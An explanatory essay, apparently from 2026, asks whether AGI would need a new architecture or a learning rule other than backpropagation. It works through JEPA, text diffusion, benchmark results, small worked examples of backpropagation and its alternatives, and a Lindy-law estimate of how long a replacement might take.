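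Sutskever thinks the ability to learn is what people should mean by general intelligence. He points out that a human being is not an AGI in the sense of knowing how to do every job. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If AGI has to be like that, it needs continual learning, though OpenAI's definition doesn't include it.

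### Do people really learn from less?

A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens. Yann LeCun says a person reading for twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through that much text, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. Someone who read at that pace for 20 years would see one token for every 20,000 the model sees, so by this measure people learn far more efficiently.

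LeCun also compares a language model's training text with what a child sees. At 3 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens amount to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes per second through the eyes. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though multiplying the figures gives 115. On this count the child has received more data than the model, so the comparison can't show that children need less. LeCun uses it to argue that they get a better kind of data.

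That claim has problems too, because bytes are a poor unit for comparing a child with a language model. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so 100 terabytes of it contain much less than 100 terabytes of information. People who are blind from birth receive none of that data and still grow up with normal intelligence. Touch, hearing and movement partly substitute for vision, but they carry far less raw data.

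Driving is a better test because both people and machines can do it. A writer for Transformer recalls from her own lessons that Florida requires 50 hours of supervised driving before a licence. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, a teenager's 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's real mileage. But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning to see and move, with eyes and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Waymo's system is also not a language model, so its need for data is hard to blame on language models in particular.

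Sutskever accepts the point about evolution for vision and movement. He doesn't think it explains how people learn mathematics and programming from little practice, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that humans may "just have better machine learning, period". This is the most persuasive version of the argument, but it has two weak points, which he partly concedes. Human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case people would be using more computation to learn from less data. He also says he has ideas about the underlying principle but can't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge whether it requires a new architecture.

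Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist quoted in the publication Transformer, doubts that human learning is better than AI learning in general. People may be better at learning what matters in the human world, such as faces and social situations, without being better at predicting how a protein folds. Mathematics is a difficult case for his view because people didn't evolve to do it, but mathematicians may have invented a kind of mathematics that suits human minds.

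The limited evidence available suggests that transformers can learn from much less text than companies normally use. The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models were modified transformers that did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly cover grammar and basic comprehension, and a BabyLM model can't write software or pass a medical exam. Still, the same mixer needed very different amounts of data depending on how its designers trained it.

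Learning by trial and error won't necessarily close the gap either. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build intelligence without imitating human data. His best-known precedent, AlphaZero, mastered chess from the rules alone, but it had to generate a huge amount of its own data by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Tworek argues that someone learning to kick a ball adjusts after each attempt, but someone learning mathematics may read a definition, think about it and understand it, with no reward and without thousands of repetitions. He suspects that the brain uses several learning methods, and a network with attention could presumably use several as well.

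### Predicting the gist

LeCun's proposed remedy is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a summary of missing content instead of the raw data. For an image, training works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the visible part of the image into vectors, which together form its representation.
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part into a representation s.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the first representation and the location of the hidden part, and outputs a guess ŝ.
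4. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error ‖ŝ − s‖², the squared distance between the guess and the actual representation.

In a video of a tree in the wind, a model that predicts pixels must guess where every leaf will be in the next frame. This is nearly impossible, and the model uses much of its capacity trying. JEPA's encoder can leave out the individual leaves and keep the fact that the branches are swaying, so the predictor only has to get the swaying right.

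The model can meet this objective without learning anything, because the prediction is always perfect if both encoders give the same output for every image. The usual fix is to exclude the second encoder from gradient descent and instead move its weights a fraction of a per cent of the way towards the first encoder's at each step. In practice, this prevents the encoders from collapsing to a constant output.

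V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, applied the method to more than a million hours of video. The team then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the scene. To move an object, the system compares many sequences of actions, chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, carries out the first action and starts again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new settings. The tasks were short and simple, but those rates are impressive for so little robot data.

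The published image and video versions of JEPA use vision transformers as encoders, which cut a picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. V-JEPA 2's predictors are transformers too. Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA is mainly a training objective, together with a way of using the trained model to plan. If AMI Labs built the first AGI from a scaled-up V-JEPA, LeCun would be right about language models, and the AGI would still be a transformer by most tests. The objective can also be added to language models. In *LLM-JEPA* (2025), Huang, LeCun and Balestriero combined it with next-token prediction in several existing models and reported better results than with next-token prediction alone.

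### Can a next-token predictor have a world model?

LeCun's case also requires that text prediction alone won't produce an adequate world model. The evidence is mixed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

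*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Its transformers learned to give almost flawless directions for taxi journeys in New York, even though the map implied by those directions contained streets that don't exist and flyovers in impossible places. When the researchers forced detours, the directions often failed.

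They also found that a transformer trained on random journeys had a much more accurate map, and handled detours much better, than one with the same architecture trained on the shortest routes. The difference seems to come from the data, because random journeys cover back streets and odd turnings that efficient routes avoid.

Explicit world models are at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes from text, but they last only a few minutes and allow few actions. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds such models, told the publication Transformer that they are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Progress will take much more data, so this approach also depends on scaling. The ideal data is first-person video of ordinary tasks, and start-ups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

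### Writing all the words at once

Text diffusion is another supposed rival to the transformer. LeCun has long argued that a model which writes one token after another can't plan properly and will drift into error. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)ⁿ of containing none. At a rate of one fatal mistake per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would contain none only 37 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, so the conclusion is too pessimistic, although the worry about long answers was reasonable.

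A diffusion model can revise any part of its text. LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues presented in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), is trained to fill in a random share of the words in a passage after they have been hidden. To write, it starts with every position hidden, predicts all the words together, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats. With 8 billion parameters, it roughly matched Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, after training on far fewer tokens. It also beat GPT-4o at supplying the line that comes before a given line of poetry, a task that suits a model with no fixed reading direction. Speed is the more obvious commercial attraction of diffusion models, and Dubach reports that Google's Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens per second.

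LLaDA, a text diffusion model, is a transformer, although *The Post-Transformer Era* lists text diffusion among the architectures competing to replace the transformer. LLaDA's designers removed the mask that stops each position from seeing later ones, and they changed the training objective and the way the model generates text. Like JEPA, LLaDA breaks with standard language models in its training objective rather than in its use of a transformer.

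Diffusion may also help with the shortage of data. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion and autoregressive models repeatedly on the same limited text. The autoregressive models soon stopped benefiting from repetition, while the diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them. Diffusion training hides different words each time, so the model can learn something new from the same passage. The improvement takes more computation and is much too small to explain how a child learns from so little data, but it came from a new training objective in the same type of network.

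### The benchmark results of 2026

Claims of a wall are harder to defend now than when Sutskever gave his interview. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

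A harness is the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for all companies, so its score of 62.7 is the one to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Both results are from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the harness and not from progress in the model.

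A player in an unfamiliar game must remember what it has tried and what happened, which is a short form of learning from experience. Better handling of the context removed nearly all the remaining failures, presumably without any change to the weights. This supports the view that memory tools can make up for much of what fixed weights lack. It provides little evidence about learning that lasts for months, since a game is over quickly.

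AI has improved as fast in mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no earlier model could, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. But no plausible correction explains a rise of that size.

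These results count against the broad claim that language models only retrieve what they have memorised. They count less against Sutskever, who already found it puzzling that models did so well on hard tests and still made elementary mistakes at work. He suspected that companies design their training with the tests in mind, and a high score on FrontierMath doesn't rule that out. The problems also have known answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The results are barely relevant to LeCun's claim about the physical world, since neither test involves handling an object or predicting how one will move.

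The scores also can't be credited to an unmodified transformer, because OpenAI has not published Astra's design. If Astra is an ordinary transformer, the 2017 design with better training can do things that many critics thought out of reach. If OpenAI changed the architecture substantially, some critics could say they were right that a change was needed, though the product would look much the same to its users.

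## Would backpropagation have to change too?

If the critics of how today's models learn are right, AGI may need a replacement for backpropagation whether or not it keeps attention. Experiments so far give this idea little support. No alternative has matched backpropagation at training a large language model from scratch, and most only estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly. The best case for a different learning rule comes from unusual hardware.

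### Backpropagation with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by a weight w₂ to get its output. If x is 2, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, the forward pass gives h = 1 and an output of 3. If the correct output is 5, the network's output is 2 too low, and the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 2.

Backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It starts at the output and works backwards:

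1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is the error, 3 − 5 = −2. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the loss.
2. The weight w₂ multiplies h, so its slope is −2 × 1 = −2.
3. The hidden value h affects the output through w₂, so its slope is −2 × 3 = −6.
4. The weight w₁ multiplies x, so its slope is −6 × 2 = −12.

Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and w₂ from 3 to 3.02. The output becomes 3.74, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.79.

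Real networks use matrices in place of single weights and apply a nonlinear function σ between layers. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, write the backward step for layer l as

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁) ∘ σ′(aₗ)

Here δₗ is the error signal at layer l, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's weight matrix with rows and columns swapped, and σ′(aₗ) is the slope of the nonlinear function at the layer's current values. Step 3 above is the same calculation without the nonlinear function.

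Backpropagation is efficient because it reuses each signal. If a thousand weights fed into h, it would use the same −6 to calculate the slope for each of them, with one more multiplication per weight. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass and gives the slope for every weight. The obvious alternative is to change one weight at a time, rerunning the network to measure the effect of each change. For a network with a billion weights, that would take a billion extra forward passes per update.

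Gradient descent doesn't require backpropagation, because there are other ways to estimate the slopes it uses to adjust the weights. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) notes that some neuroscientists have rejected gradient descent as a theory of the brain because backpropagation seems biologically implausible, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

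### One rule, many architectures

The choice of architecture doesn't fix the learning rule, and examples exist of all four combinations:

| | Trained with backpropagation | Trained or tuned without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nearly all current language models | Qwen models, fine-tuned with evolution strategies after ordinary pre-training |
| Not a transformer | LSTMs and pure Mamba networks | EGG, a small recurrent language model trained from scratch with evolution strategies |

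Both examples on the right come from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025). Evolution strategies try random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that work. Every strong model with a published training method is on the left, whereas EGG, on the right, has only six layers and hidden vectors of 256 numbers.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys 32 combinations of architecture and learning rule. Half use exact gradients from backpropagation. Another seven approximate the gradient or obtain it by other means, each in a different way. The counts depend on what the survey includes, but they show fairly clearly that researchers have found many ways for a network to compute and few ways to train one at scale. Even delta-rule layers get their fixed weights from backpropagation.

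### What the critics object to

One objection comes from biology. Step 3 of the example used the weight w₂ a second time, in reverse. A brain would need a separate connection to carry that signal back, exactly as strong as the forward one. *FFR* (2026), a paper on an alternative rule, notes that brains have no plausible way to keep two sets of synapses matched like this. It adds that backpropagation freezes the network's activity while the errors travel back, which brains don't appear to do. Brains have many feedback connections, but *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that these seem to serve other purposes.

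This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the brain uses backpropagation. It matters for AI only if the brain's method is better. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that brains learn better and faster than the best AI systems. Even if they do, the way they adjust synapses may not be the reason.

One engineering objection to backpropagation is that it uses a lot of memory. Steps 2 and 4 needed the values of h and x, so a computer has to keep the values from every layer until the backward pass reaches them. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) lists memory use and biological implausibility as two long-standing complaints. A 60-layer model with vectors of 8,000 numbers, reading 4,000 tokens, has to store almost two billion numbers even if each layer keeps only one vector per token, and real layers keep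 several. Engineers can reduce memory use by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest, which takes up to one more forward pass.

The backward pass also makes layers wait, which researchers call backward locking. The slope for w₁ was unavailable until step 3 had finished, and in a deep network the first layer has to wait for all the others. When a model's layers are spread over many processors, some processors sit idle, although sending several batches of text through in quick succession removes most of the idle time.

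Backpropagation has more trouble with long recurrent chains. A recurrent network that reads 1,000 tokens has to pass its error signal back through 1,000 steps. Over just 100 steps, a signal that shrinks by a tenth at each step almost disappears, and one that grows by a tenth at each step increases almost 14,000-fold. Attention connects distant tokens directly, which gives the error signal a short path back. Backpropagation therefore suits transformers better than it does many rival architectures, and the problem is most serious for designs that run the same layers many times.

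### A shortcut through long chains

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving model, updates its internal state over many steps but backpropagates only through the last update of each of its two modules, treating everything before that as fixed. The memory needed for training therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The justification assumes that the state settles down. Suppose each step replaces a state z with 0.5z + w, where w is a weight. The state settles at 2w, so raising w by 1 raises the final state by 2. That effect is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, where the first term comes from the last step and the rest come from earlier steps. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, so it has the right sign but half the right size.

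If each step kept 0.9 of the old state instead of 0.5, the full effect would be 10 and the one-step gradient would still be 1. With many weights, the missing terms can change the direction of the update as well as its size. The approximation is also hard to justify if the state hasn't settled.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, doubted that HRM's state had settled, so she replaced its one-step gradient with backpropagation through a full round of recursion. When she put the one-step gradient back, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87 to 57 per cent. The one-step gradient therefore seems to save memory but reduce accuracy, and it probably isn't a reason for HRM's success. It is also only a small departure from backpropagation, since HRM still uses ordinary backpropagation within the steps it keeps.

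### How close the alternatives come

Other researchers have tried to eliminate the backward pass. The table lists some of the most demanding tests of their methods, taken from Al Mubasher and Awad's survey and from experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Sarkar and colleagues. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 is a much easier set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

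| Learning rule | How a layer learns what to change | Test | Result | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | Output error through fixed random weights | ImageNet, small vision transformer | 0.7% correct | 73.6% |
| The same, with learned nonlinear feedback | Output error through a small helper network | ImageNet, small vision transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Weight Mirror | Error through learned copies of the forward weights | ImageNet, 50-layer network | 76.6% | 77.1% |
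| Predictive coding | Errors in predictions between neighbouring layers | Reduced ImageNet, about 15 layers | Approaches backpropagation | – |
| Equilibrium propagation | Change in activity after a nudge to the output | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | About 89% |
| Forward-forward | Its own score for real and false data | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Evolution strategies, fine-tuning | Random changes to the weights | Mathematics contest, 14-billion-parameter language model | 30%, up from 13% | Not tested at this size |
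| Evolution strategies, from scratch | Random changes to the weights | Small language model | 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.58, with far less compute |

The Weight Mirror comes closest to matching backpropagation on a hard test, but it is also the alternative most similar to backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad distinguish it from strictly local rules, in which no error signal travels through the network. They would revise their conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or a GPT-style language model with similar compute, but they found no such result.

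### Sending the error back by another route

Feedback alignment deals with the matching-synapses problem by sending the error back through random weights. It's surprising that this can work, because a random weight can have the wrong sign. If step 3 of the example multiplied the error by −1 instead of 3, the signal at h would be 2 instead of −6, and w₁ would move in the wrong direction.

But if the steps are small, the network still learns. As w₁ falls, h eventually becomes negative, which reverses the slope for w₂, so w₂ starts to fall too. The output drops from 3 to about −6 before it recovers. Training ends with w₁ near −2.83 and w₂ near −0.88, which gives the correct output of 5. By then w₂ has the same sign as the random feedback weight, which is the alignment the method is named for, so the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction.

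Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to every layer at once, each through its own random matrix, so no layer has to wait for another to pass the error back. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) tested it on eight tasks with eleven architectures. It matched backpropagation on some systems that predict which adverts people will click on. It fell further behind on a transformer language model, and the researchers suspected that the usual ways of building and tuning transformers suit backpropagation.

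The 0.7 per cent result on ImageNet is much worse, barely above guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed random matrix. The correct feedback for a layer depends on everything that follows it, which is nonlinear and changes with each input, and a fixed matrix can't reflect that. They instead give each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the right answer from that layer's values. The slopes of the helper network replace the matrix.

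This raised the score substantially, to 66.3 per cent, but the method still relies heavily on backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided the vision transformer into three modules and used ordinary gradients inside each one. In another test, they split a 32-layer network into 16 modules instead of 4, which removed more of the backward pass, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent. Full backpropagation reached 92.2 per cent.

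They estimate that the backward pass on that network would be 4.4 times as fast. This is an upper limit on the speedup in a real system, because the estimate counts only the slowest layer and assumes that all the others run at the same time.

The Weight Mirror instead trains the feedback weights to match the forward ones. It performs about as well as backpropagation, which suggests that the problem of matching synapses can be solved, or at least that exact symmetry isn't necessary. But the error still has to travel through the layers in order, so the method doesn't address waiting or memory.

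### Letting the network settle

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the values of the next, and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors before it changes any weights. If we fix the output of the earlier two-weight network at the correct value, 5, the input predicts that the hidden value h is 1, but an output of 5 requires h to be 1.67. The network settles at h = 1.6, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

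That leaves an error of 0.6 at h and 0.2 at the output, since 3 × 1.6 is 4.8. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at one end of its connection times the value at the other, so it needs no information from further away. This product is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for w₁ and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for w₂. Both weights rise, as they did under backpropagation, though in different proportions.

Equilibrium propagation pulls the output only slightly towards the correct value. The network settles once without the pull and once with it, and the weights change according to the difference between the two settled states. In the example, with the same error formula and a pull of strength 0.01, dividing the differences by 0.01 gives 10.9 for w₁ and 1.9 for w₂. Backpropagation gave 12 and 2, and a weaker pull would give values closer to those.

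Both methods treat learning as reshaping an energy landscape. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that lowers the energy of states that fit the data and raises the energy of others.

Settling took no time in an example with one hidden value, but it takes many rounds in a large network. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, a version of predictive coding that reproduces backpropagation's gradients needs about 100 times the compute. Neither method has been shown to work on full ImageNet or on a language model. Settling also sends information through w₂ in both directions, so in this basic form neither method avoids the matching-synapses problem.

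### Hinton and the forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton has changed his mind about backpropagation more than once. He helped popularize it in 1986, though he says people give him too much credit for inventing it. In a 2016 talk, he answered four arguments that the brain can't use backpropagation. One was that people mostly learn without being given correct answers. According to a summary in Thinking Complete's *Backpropagation everywhere* (2018), Hinton replied that a brain could produce its own error signals, for example by trying to reconstruct its input. Another was that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes instead of precise numbers, but he thought the spikes could help prevent overfitting.

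A year later he told Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that the field should probably start again. But in 2020 he, Lillicrap and others suggested that the brain might do something similar to backpropagation. In Synced's (2020) summary, feedback connections could change the activity of neurons, and the differences in activity could carry the error signals.

In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and the other uses false data, such as the same picture with the label "3". Each layer is trained on its own objective of making its "goodness" high for real data and low for false data. Goodness can be the sum of the layer's squared values, so a layer with the values 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5. The layer then rescales its values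 to a fixed length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could separate real from false data by the size of those values alone and would learn nothing new.

The layers don't need to store anything for a backward pass or wait for an error signal. But an early layer gets no information about what the later layers need. Lin and colleagues say this lack of coordination often limits methods that train each layer separately, and it probably explains much of the 50-point gap on ImageNet.

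After leaving Google in 2023, Hinton said that language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain, because they hold far more knowledge in far fewer connections. He may still be right that the brain doesn't use backpropagation, but if backpropagation is better than the brain's method, AI developers have no reason to give it up just because it is biologically implausible.

### Learning from random changes

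Evolution strategies come closest to a practical alternative to backpropagation for language models. They make many copies of a model with slightly different weights, score each copy on a task, and move the weights towards those of the copies that did well. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, this takes only forward passes. The computer therefore has nothing to store for a backward pass, and any score that ranks the copies will work.

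In the two-weight network, raising both weights by a tiny amount reduces the loss by 14 times that amount (12 from w₁ and 2 from w₂). The method measures only the total change, so it credits 14 to each weight. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ reduces the loss by 10 times the amount, so w₁ gets a credit of 10 and w₂ a credit of −10. The averages over the two trials are 12 for w₁ and 2 for w₂, the same values backpropagation gives, but the single-trial estimates for w₂ (14 and −10) are both far from 2.

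The more weights a model has, the noisier the estimate for each one, because changes to all the other weights also affect the result. If a model has d weights and the software tries N random directions, the noise is about √(d/N) times as long as the true gradient. With a billion weights and a million directions, it is about 32 times as long. With 100 directions, it is more than 3,000 times as long.

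Fine-tuning large language models this way works, even though the limitation above seems to rule it out. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) did it by adjusting all of the models' weights. According to Sarkar and colleagues, it used only about a hundred random directions per update and beat GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method based on backpropagation, at an arithmetic puzzle called countdown.

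Sarkar and colleagues made the method much faster by giving the random changes a simple structure. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, they draw two lists of 4,000 random numbers and multiply them together, instead of drawing 16 million numbers. All the copies can then share the main matrix multiplication. On the Countdown task, a recurrent model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO with the same hardware and time. When they fine-tuned transformers, their method did about as well as GRPO.

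One reason it works is that a trained model's score on a new task seems to depend on relatively few combinations of its weights, so noise in the others does little harm. If the score of a model with a billion weights depended on only 100 combinations of them, the noise would do roughly as much damage as it would in a model with 100 weights. Another reason is that reinforcement learning is noisy even with backpropagation, which makes exact gradients less useful. GRPO often has only a single score for an answer of a thousand tokens.

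Pre-training has neither advantage. The model starts from random weights, and backpropagation can use a correct answer for every token. Sarkar and colleagues did train EGG from scratch, but their largest setting used over a million copies and about 180 times the GPU-hours of the transformer they compared it with. With only two copies, EGG did much worse.

EGG's better score in the table is also less impressive than it looks, because the transformer used plain gradient descent with small batches, not the better methods companies use. Both models were poor, since ordinary file-compression programs typically need fewer than three bits per byte for English text. The experiment shows that pre-training without gradients is possible, but at a scale far below anything useful.

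Fine-tuning with evolution strategies may also have a hidden drawback. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) extended the earlier work to more datasets and found that models lost other abilities in the process. The tolerance for noise may explain this, since a random change that has no effect on arithmetic puzzles could still damage a model's ability in French.

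### Does a new architecture need a new learning rule?

An architectural break doesn't seem to require a new learning rule, since neither the transformer nor Mamba needed one. Even networks that communicate in spikes, as neurons do, can use backpropagation if the software replaces the sudden jump of a spike with a smooth curve. Al Mubasher and Awad report that one such network reached 85.7 per cent on ImageNet.

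Not all of the transformer's challengers want to replace backpropagation. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway thinks it works well for learning and that models fall short in reasoning. His company's BDH-CQ, which revises its answers repeatedly, fits this view. Sutskever and Tworek think the main weakness is in learning. The alternatives have failed to beat backpropagation, which supports Kosowski's view of how to train a model but doesn't address Tworek's complaint that models stop learning after training.

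A new learning rule wouldn't be enough for a break either, since the Qwen models that Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned are still transformers. But it could change which architectures are practical. Training a nonlinear recurrent network can leave much of a processor idle, and evolution strategies can fill that capacity with copies of the model. They also favour models with a fixed-size memory, because a KV cache for each copy would leave room for fewer copies. If the method needed much less compute, developers would have a new reason to replace attention.

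Continual learning is a weaker reason to replace backpropagation than it seems, because any method that accurately estimates the same gradient will cause the same forgetting. The remedy probably depends more on which weights change, and when, than on how the gradient is calculated. Evolution strategies are attractive here because they need only forward passes, in the same number format that a model uses to answer questions. A model could therefore in principle learn on the machines that serve it, though the evidence of forgetting makes this unappealing for now.

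New hardware is a better reason to replace backpropagation. A processor that computes with light or analogue currents may be fast and efficient but hard to run backwards. That was part of the motivation for the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't need an exact model of what the hardware does. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that scatters laser light to multiply by a huge random matrix, the main operation in direct feedback alignment. The device performs up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts.

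The researchers used the optical device to help train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters on film dialogue. About 330 million of the parameters received the optical signal directly, and the researchers used ordinary backpropagation inside each block. The model could read only 24 tokens at a time, and training took about 20 hours, compared with two hours using backpropagation on a graphics processor. The device did better with very large layers. On a 96-layer network close to the graphics processor's memory limit, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for the graphics processor. That 2 per cent saving is too small to justify changing hardware, but if such devices became much cheaper to run than graphics processors, a somewhat worse learning rule could be worth using.

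## How likely is a replacement before AGI, and how much delay would it cause?

If AGI needs a new architecture or learning rule, that would delay AGI only if the new design arrived after everything else was ready. Suppose the necessary chips, data, money and engineering will be in place in 2031. A design that works at scale by 2029 would then cause no delay, while one that works only in 2036 would delay AGI by five years. A replacement that isn't strictly needed could also bring AGI forward, for example if transformers were on course to reach it in 2032 but a better design got there in 2030.

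Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a similar argument in May 2026 against the view that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He granted the premise for the sake of argument but denied that the conclusion follows.

### The Lindy estimate

Alexander uses his family tree of paradigms to ask how long it will be until the next advance as big as the transformer, or as big as deep learning itself. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects a comparable advance in nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives sixteen years for an advance of that size. He gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

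He doesn't give a formula, but his figures match a standard one. Suppose a design will last T years in total and we happen to look at it at a random moment in that span. The fraction of its life already over, a/T for a design aged a, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The design lasts at least x more years if T is at least a + x, which is the same as saying that a/T is at most a/(a + x). So

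P(lasting x more years) = a / (a + x)

This equals one half when x = a, which gives the medians of nine years for the transformer and sixteen for deep learning. It equals three quarters when x = a/3, so the chance of replacement is 25 per cent within 3 years for the transformer and within 5.3 years for deep learning. The table gives the chance that a successor has arrived after other intervals.

| Years from 2026 | Advance as big as the transformer | Advance as big as deep learning |
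|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |
| 50 | 85% | 76% |

Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it will take, so someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still take AGI by 2030 seriously. That follows if one accepts the formula, but the same formula makes a delay more likely than not. If everything else is ready in 2031, a transformer-sized advance has a 36 per cent chance of arriving in time. In the median case it arrives in 2035, four years late, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it takes more than 27 years. An advance as big as deep learning would be eleven years late in the median case.

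### How much the estimate can bear

The evidence behind these numbers is very thin. Alexander's tree contains two advances of the relevant size since 2010, deep learning and the transformer, which give only one completed gap, of seven years. The formula uses the age of the current design instead of that gap. It also relies on the assumption that we are looking at a random moment, which is doubtful if people ask about replacements mostly when rivals start to look good.

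Hindsight also affects the dates, but this changes the estimate only slightly. If deep learning began in 2012 instead of 2010, the formula reaches a 25 per cent chance after 4.7 years instead of 5.3. The choice of which events to count matters more. If AGI needs only one more advance as big as chain of thought, which Alexander dates to 2024, the formula gives a median wait of two years and a 25 per cent chance within eight months.

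The estimate depends just as much on how we measure age, which the formula doesn't specify. Alexander thinks that good ideas get harder to find but that fields also gain researchers, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He expects AI to progress faster than the Lindy estimate because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI will soon help them. We could account for this by measuring age in research effort instead of years. If effort doubles every two years (an invented figure), the field will do as much work in about the next two years as it has done since 2017, and the median wait falls from nine years to two.

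Another problem with the formula is that Lindy's law is about how long things survive, and a big advance can arrive while the older design is still in use inside it. The transformer is a kind of deep learning, and its per-position layers are multi-layer perceptrons, which Alexander dates to 1967. People may also not notice at first how big an advance is. In 2017 the transformer was a better translation system, and it took several years to spread to nearly everything else. A paper published last year could turn out to describe the transformer's successor, in which case the successor already exists and only has to spread.

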